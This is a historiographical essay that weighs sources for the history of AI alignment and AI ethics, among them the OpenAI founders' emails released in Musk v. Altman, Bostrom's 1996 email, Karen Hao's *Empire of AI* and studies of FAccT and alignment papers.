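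| Reported books | How the accounts of many witnesses fit together | Readers cannot check anonymous sources |

### Papers, posts and memories

Published papers have fixed texts and dates, but someone still has to choose which to read. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues studied the idea of human values behind alignment research. They began with four papers that each had more than 1,000 citations, collected 576 later papers that cited them, and kept the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Most of these never defined values and used people's preferences as a stand-in.

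This result is in one respect stronger than it looks, because Smart and colleagues had already discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. But the four starting papers all came from researchers at AI companies and dealt with training models on human preferences, so a search that starts from them will mostly find papers about preferences. If Smart and colleagues had started from Yudkowsky or Russell, they might have found a different theory of value.

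Forum posts and web pages can change after publication, so a historian who quotes the current version may attribute later wording to the original date. MIRI keeps a page of its superseded papers, which prevents this mistake for MIRI's work. For most other sites, the best a historian can do is cite an archived copy and its date. This precaution matters most when a claim survives only online, like the conflicting testimony about who named alignment.

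Mailing lists can also preserve messages that their writers regret. In 1996 Bostrom, then 23, wrote to the Extropians' list that he thought Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the claim. Years later he learned that Émile Torres was likely to publish the email, and in January 2023 he released it himself with an apology. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, recounts that Torres and others took it as evidence that longtermism had a hateful, eugenic motive. The email is good evidence of what Bostrom believed at the time and felt able to say on that list, but weak evidence about a movement that formed much later and whose members mostly had probably not read it. Bostrom also says that he apologised within 24 hours of sending it, which readers could check against the list's archive.

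Ough relies on interviews for the founding of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. According to the institute's lore, Bostrom sat near James Martin, a rich IT entrepreneur, at a university dinner and won him over. Bostrom can't remember which dinner was which and Martin died in 2013, so only a second-hand anecdote remains, as Ough acknowledges. On the institute's closure in 2024, Ough cites several former staff who blamed Oxford's philosophy faculty, while the university sent only its general statement. In a 2021 resignation letter that partly balances their account, Owen Cotton-Barratt complained that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of good relations with the university.

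The book also gets some dates wrong. It says Torres found the 1996 email "seventeen years later", which would be 2013, and it dates the collapse of Bankman-Fried's business to October 2022 instead of November.

### Who released the OpenAI emails

Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. He left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business. The lawsuit made hundreds of private messages public in several batches. They are the most direct evidence of what the founders of a leading AI company wanted.

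| Date | Who chose the messages | What they wanted to show |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | OpenAI | Musk knew that OpenAI needed billions, and wanted control |
| November 2024 | Musk's lawyers | The founders had promised a nonprofit |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Musk had wanted a for-profit company |
| April and May 2026 | Both sides, for the trial | Who promised what, and when Musk knew of any breach |

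Each side had a reason to publish what the other left out, so the batches are more reliable together than separately, but they still omit whatever neither side needed. In early 2018, for instance, Altman told Musk that OpenAI's safety team had many concerns about a plan to raise money by selling a digital currency. A historian of alignment would want the details, but the email doesn't include them. Many other messages only arrange a call or a meeting, and nobody kept a record of what people said.

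Sources disagree even on how much Musk gave OpenAI. In 2023 Musk wrote on Twitter that he had given about $100 million. OpenAI said it had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial give $38 million, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure, but also describe the nonprofit as "funded primarily by Musk". That description can't be right if the other donors gave more than twice as much. The safest source to check is the statement of 56 undisputed facts that both sides signed for the trial, since neither would readily have conceded a false number that helped the other.

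The emails also show how a company announcement can mislead. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said that its backers had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only a tiny part of this in the next few years. Musk had asked for that number the month before because he thought $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside the budgets of Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. By OpenAI's later count, the nonprofit received roughly $135 million, so using the announced figure as a record of funding would overstate the money about sevenfold.

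### Why the founders started OpenAI

OpenAI's founders were more specific in private than in their public promise to benefit everyone. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to the whole plan. The following February, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

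OpenAI's founders worried at least as much about who would control a powerful machine as about whether it would have the right goals. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and the possible dictators they had in mind were Demis Hassabis and Musk himself. Accounts of alignment that start from I. J. Good's intelligence explosion or from transhumanism largely leave out this motive, which is closer to the worry about concentrated power usually associated with AI ethics.

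The older idea still played a part, through a documented link between Bostrom and OpenAI. Ough quotes Altman, at 29, calling Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Altman turned 30 in April 2015, so he had read the book before he wrote to Musk about starting a laboratory.

In his May email, Altman was asking for help from Musk, a possible funder who feared Google's plans. The email is therefore better evidence of what Altman thought would persuade Musk than of his own motives. Even Altman's co-founders were unsure of his motives, and in 2017 they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

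Progress reports to a funder need the same caution. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would "completely solve" the problem of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a program) by the end of August, but it did not. Six months later Brockman wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years, which did not happen either.

Profit became important later. In 2015 Altman wanted the researchers' financial rewards to be independent of what they built. By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided they would need billions of dollars for computers, and they began planning a for-profit company. That September, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return" within two or three years drive their decisions. The admission is unusually credible because OpenAI published it even though it embarrassed the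 people who made it.

The emails fit the suggestion that conviction mattered more at first and money later, though they do little to test the TESCREAL argument. The best-known messages from 2015 do not discuss a posthuman future, but lawyers arguing about a charity had no reason to look for messages on that subject.

An email from January 2018 gives some support to Gleiberman's claim that talk of safety disarms critics. In it, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", and his advice for keeping it included working harder on safety and trying to remain a nonprofit. But he also wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," so he may have believed in safety as well as finding it useful.

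### Headings, copies and cuttings

OpenAI (2024) arranged its December batch as a timeline, with a summary above each group of messages. These summaries are part of its argument against Musk, and they don't always match the messages below them. One quotes him as saying in September 2017 that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" and omits the words that follow in the email, "but this will change quickly".

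In the rest of that email, Musk proposed to appoint four directors, alongside three for the other founders. This would give him 57% of a board of seven, but only 25% of the 16-member board he thought likely in the end. But he also proposed that a new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Any two directors could block a newcomer, so Musk's four could have kept the board small and him in charge. The shortened quotation OpenAI published makes him look greedier than the full sentence does, but the voting rule supports OpenAI's complaint that he might have kept control.

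OpenAI also summarises the letter that Brockman and Sutskever sent a week later as a rejection of Musk's terms. They addressed the letter to Altman too, and told him that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. OpenAI's summary omits this passage, though OpenAI printed it in full. OpenAI's copy of the letter has "even the non-solicit agreement" where the copy in the court exhibits has "given the non-solicit agreement". The difference hardly affects the story, but it is a reason to say which copy a quotation comes from.

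News reports cut the messages further. Axios (2024) reported that Musk had endorsed a for-profit structure in which he would have held most of the equity, and followed this with his 2015 remark that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. But he demanded most of the equity two years later, in 2017. Fortune cited another line, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it", as evidence that Musk endorsed OpenAI's fundraising. The full email, from December 2018, sounds more like a prediction of failure, because he gives OpenAI a 0% chance of mattering beside Google unless it changes dramatically.

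### The state of the case in 2026

The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The documents did not settle the case. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) cited no conclusive evidence, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the outcome depended on whom the jurors believed.

On 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary that cites the court filings, the time limits came first on the verdict form, and jurors had to skip the remaining questions if the claims were late. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Microsoft had helped it do so.

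The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) first reported that OpenAI had apparently convinced the jury by arguing that Musk himself had proposed a for-profit structure. An update the next day showed the verdict form, which doesn't support that claim. The word "appeals" in the headline is also premature. Musk said he would appeal, but Mondaq, whose account runs to 10 August, reports that he had not yet filed a notice of appeal. He had asked the court for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost, which would let him appeal at once, but the court had not granted it.

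The rest of the case continues. Musk and his company xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing rivals. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business. In June the judge expressed doubts about the remaining claims because competition in AI is so fierce, but she asked for fuller arguments instead of dismissing them. In July she appointed a mediator, who will help manage the litigation if the two sides can't settle.

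A history of OpenAI should not cite the verdict as proof that the company kept or broke its founding promise. The trial also influenced which documents became famous. Because the time limits for suing depended on what Musk knew and when, OpenAI's lawyers looked for signs that he had known for years, and had much less reason to look for messages about why anyone cared about safety.

### *Empire of AI*

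Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* draws on about 300 interviews. More than 90 of the interviewees were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, and Hao also obtained internal documents and messages. OpenAI and Altman declined to cooperate. Altman said publicly in 2025 that they had taken part in only two forthcoming books about him and the company, neither of them Hao's.

So Hao, unlike Mallaby with Hassabis, had no access to lose, but she depended on people willing to talk without the company's approval. Employees who left after a quarrel may be more willing to do that than contented ones. Readers often can't tell who described a scene, so they can't allow for that person's motives. A scene is safer to rely on if it also appears in a court exhibit, because Hao and the lawyers collected their evidence separately.

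The best-known dispute over the book concerns water. Hao reported that a planned Google data centre in Chile could use more than a thousand times as much water as the residents of Cerrillos, a district of greater Santiago, use in a year. In late 2025 the writer Andy Masley pointed out that this could not be right. The book had treated the residents' figure as litres when it was in cubic metres, which are 1,000 times larger, so the true ratio was about one to one. Hao acknowledged the error and issued a correction.

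The error about a Chilean district's water use weakens one of the examples behind Hao's argument that AI companies behave like empires, though a data centre that could use as much water as a district might still worry its neighbours. The error doesn't affect what OpenAI's staff told Hao about their employer. It remained in a widely reviewed book for months, probably because reviewers who knew about OpenAI's board had no reason to know how much water a Chilean district uses.

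### Papers about groups that name no group

For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Abeba Birhane and six colleagues read more than 500 papers from four years of the FAccT and AIES conferences to see whom the field's own research leaves out. They recorded whether each paper dealt with a concrete use or with people's experience, how much it addressed groups that AI harms or threatens, and whether it named those groups. They concluded that most of the papers had commendable aims but considered AI's effects on marginalised people only superficially.

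Laufer and colleagues had classed most of the FAccT papers they read as work on fairness. That is compatible with the result from Birhane's group, which measured how closely papers examined their topic rather than what the topic was. A paper can propose a rule for treating "group A" and "group B" equally, and so count as work on fairness, without mentioning anyone who has lost a job or a loan.

"Shallow" is a judgement, and another team might have drawn the line elsewhere. Birhane also co-wrote the study of 94 alignment papers with Smart and Shazeda Ahmed, who had earlier studied how the AI safety community formed. All three studies find that a field has overlooked perspectives from outside it. They use different evidence, but their authors overlap, so they are less independent than studies by three separate teams would be.

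### Omissions that change an explanation

An omission matters only if including the missing work would change a date, a cause, or the account of how an idea spread.

Histories of alignment that say researchers taught GPT-3 to follow instructions leave out data workers, the people who label and rank examples for AI companies. In the method that OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. Researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained the language model to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. The contractors agreed only about three-quarters of the time. Alignment became useful at that point partly because companies could hire people by the task to make such judgements, and the "human values" involved were largely those of a few dozen contractors following OpenAI's guidelines. Smart and colleagues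 note that researchers have begun to replace human annotators with AI models, so this labour explains the method's early years better than its later ones.

Including Soviet planning, by contrast, would mostly just lengthen the list. In 1958 the economist Alec Nove described Soviet factories that met their targets in wasteful ways, for example by making goods too heavy when the plan counted tons. This closely resembles reward hacking, but there is no known link between Nove and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". "Concrete Problems" does cite a related rule from British monetary economics, Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target. That citation already shows that the field drew on economics, and including Nove would not change when or why alignment research began. A citation or letter linking him to the field could change that judgement.

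System-safety engineering, the study of how whole systems fail, also offers a different way to explain accidents. Nissenbaum's early work on accountability discussed the Therac-25 radiation machine, drawing on an investigation by the engineers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner. They found that an older machine, the Therac-20, had one of the same software errors but had hurt nobody, because separate hardware stopped it from giving an overdose. The makers had left that hardware out of the Therac-25. So accountability for software has roots in engineering as well as moral philosophy. "Concrete Problems" looks mainly for faults in how a machine learns or what it is rewarded for, whereas an engineer would also ask what was supposed to catch the fault. Smart and colleagues cite recent critics who take the engineer's view and blame accidents on ordinary decisions about design, data and release.

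The influence of military money is harder to judge. The American military paid for much early AI research, but it supported so many laboratories that its funding can't explain why only some researchers became worried. A narrower and more promising claim is that military money encouraged research on explainability. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme to make AI systems explain their decisions, and explainability later became the most common subject within FAccT's work on transparency. A historian could check how many of those papers acknowledge DARPA. If many do, explanations that rely on civil rights, journalism and company money will need to include military funding too.

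Critics from the 1970s to the 1990s change the account of when these concerns arose more than the account of how a research community formed around them. In a 1976 book, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that there are tasks computers should not do even if they can. In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam asked whose knowledge went into AI systems and argued that the supposedly neutral knower was in effect a man. Her examples included Cyc, a huge collection of hand-written common-sense facts, so this kind of criticism did not depend on machine learning. Neither book has a documented link to the founding of the FAT/ML workshops.

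Philip Agre's account may explain why the field formed so late, though it is only one man's testimony. Agre trained in AI at MIT and later became a critic of it. In 1997 he described how hard it was to make criticism from the humanities intelligible to other AI researchers, who expected an objection to come with a better program. If he was right, the 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues had an advantage over Adam's book because it stated the problem mathematically.

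Work outside North America and western Europe gives mixed results too:

- **China** appears in the OpenAI emails as a reason for changing course. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company from 2018. This adds a cause, though it concerns how Californians saw China and leaves out what Chinese researchers thought about safety or fairness.
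- **Japan** limits how far an American explanation reaches. In 2014 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence put a female robot with a broom on the cover of its journal, and many people objected that it was sexist. The society set up an ethics committee the same year, two years before ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS.
- **Chile** offers a different line of descent from Wiener. In the early 1970s the British cybernetician Stafford Beer helped Salvador Allende's government to link state-run factories by telex. The project does not explain alignment research, but it counts against drawing a single line from Wiener to alignment.
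- **African** work enters the history in two ways. Kenyan contractors labelled abusive text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour, as Time reported in 2023, and they belong in the explanation with the other data workers. Sabelo Mhlambi's 2020 essay on ubuntu, the idea that people are persons through their relations with others, offers another standard for judging AI but does not explain how the American field began.

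### The reply that every history selects

Historians can answer that nobody can include everything. A chapter on alignment that also covered Soviet factories and Chilean telex machines would be hard to follow. The critics are selective too. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* covers two conferences that publish in English, so it leaves out most of the world's writing on the subject.

This is a good reply to a demand for completeness, but it fails when the missing work would change the explanation, as with data workers, or when the omissions follow a pattern. A history of OpenAI can reasonably leave out any particular contractor. If it leaves out everyone who worked by the hour, the historian is in effect assuming that only founders and researchers make history, and should defend that assumption openly.

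Sometimes histories leave people out because few records of their work survive. OpenAI's founders left emails that two teams of lawyers searched for years, but a contractor who ranked chatbot answers in 2021 may have signed a confidentiality agreement and left little more than a payment record. Interviews are then almost the only way to fill the gap, and they become less reliable every year.

Another reason to include people in a history is to give them credit, whether or not their work helps explain what came later. Adam asked a question in 1998 that others later became well known for asking, and she deserves credit for it even if none of them had read her.
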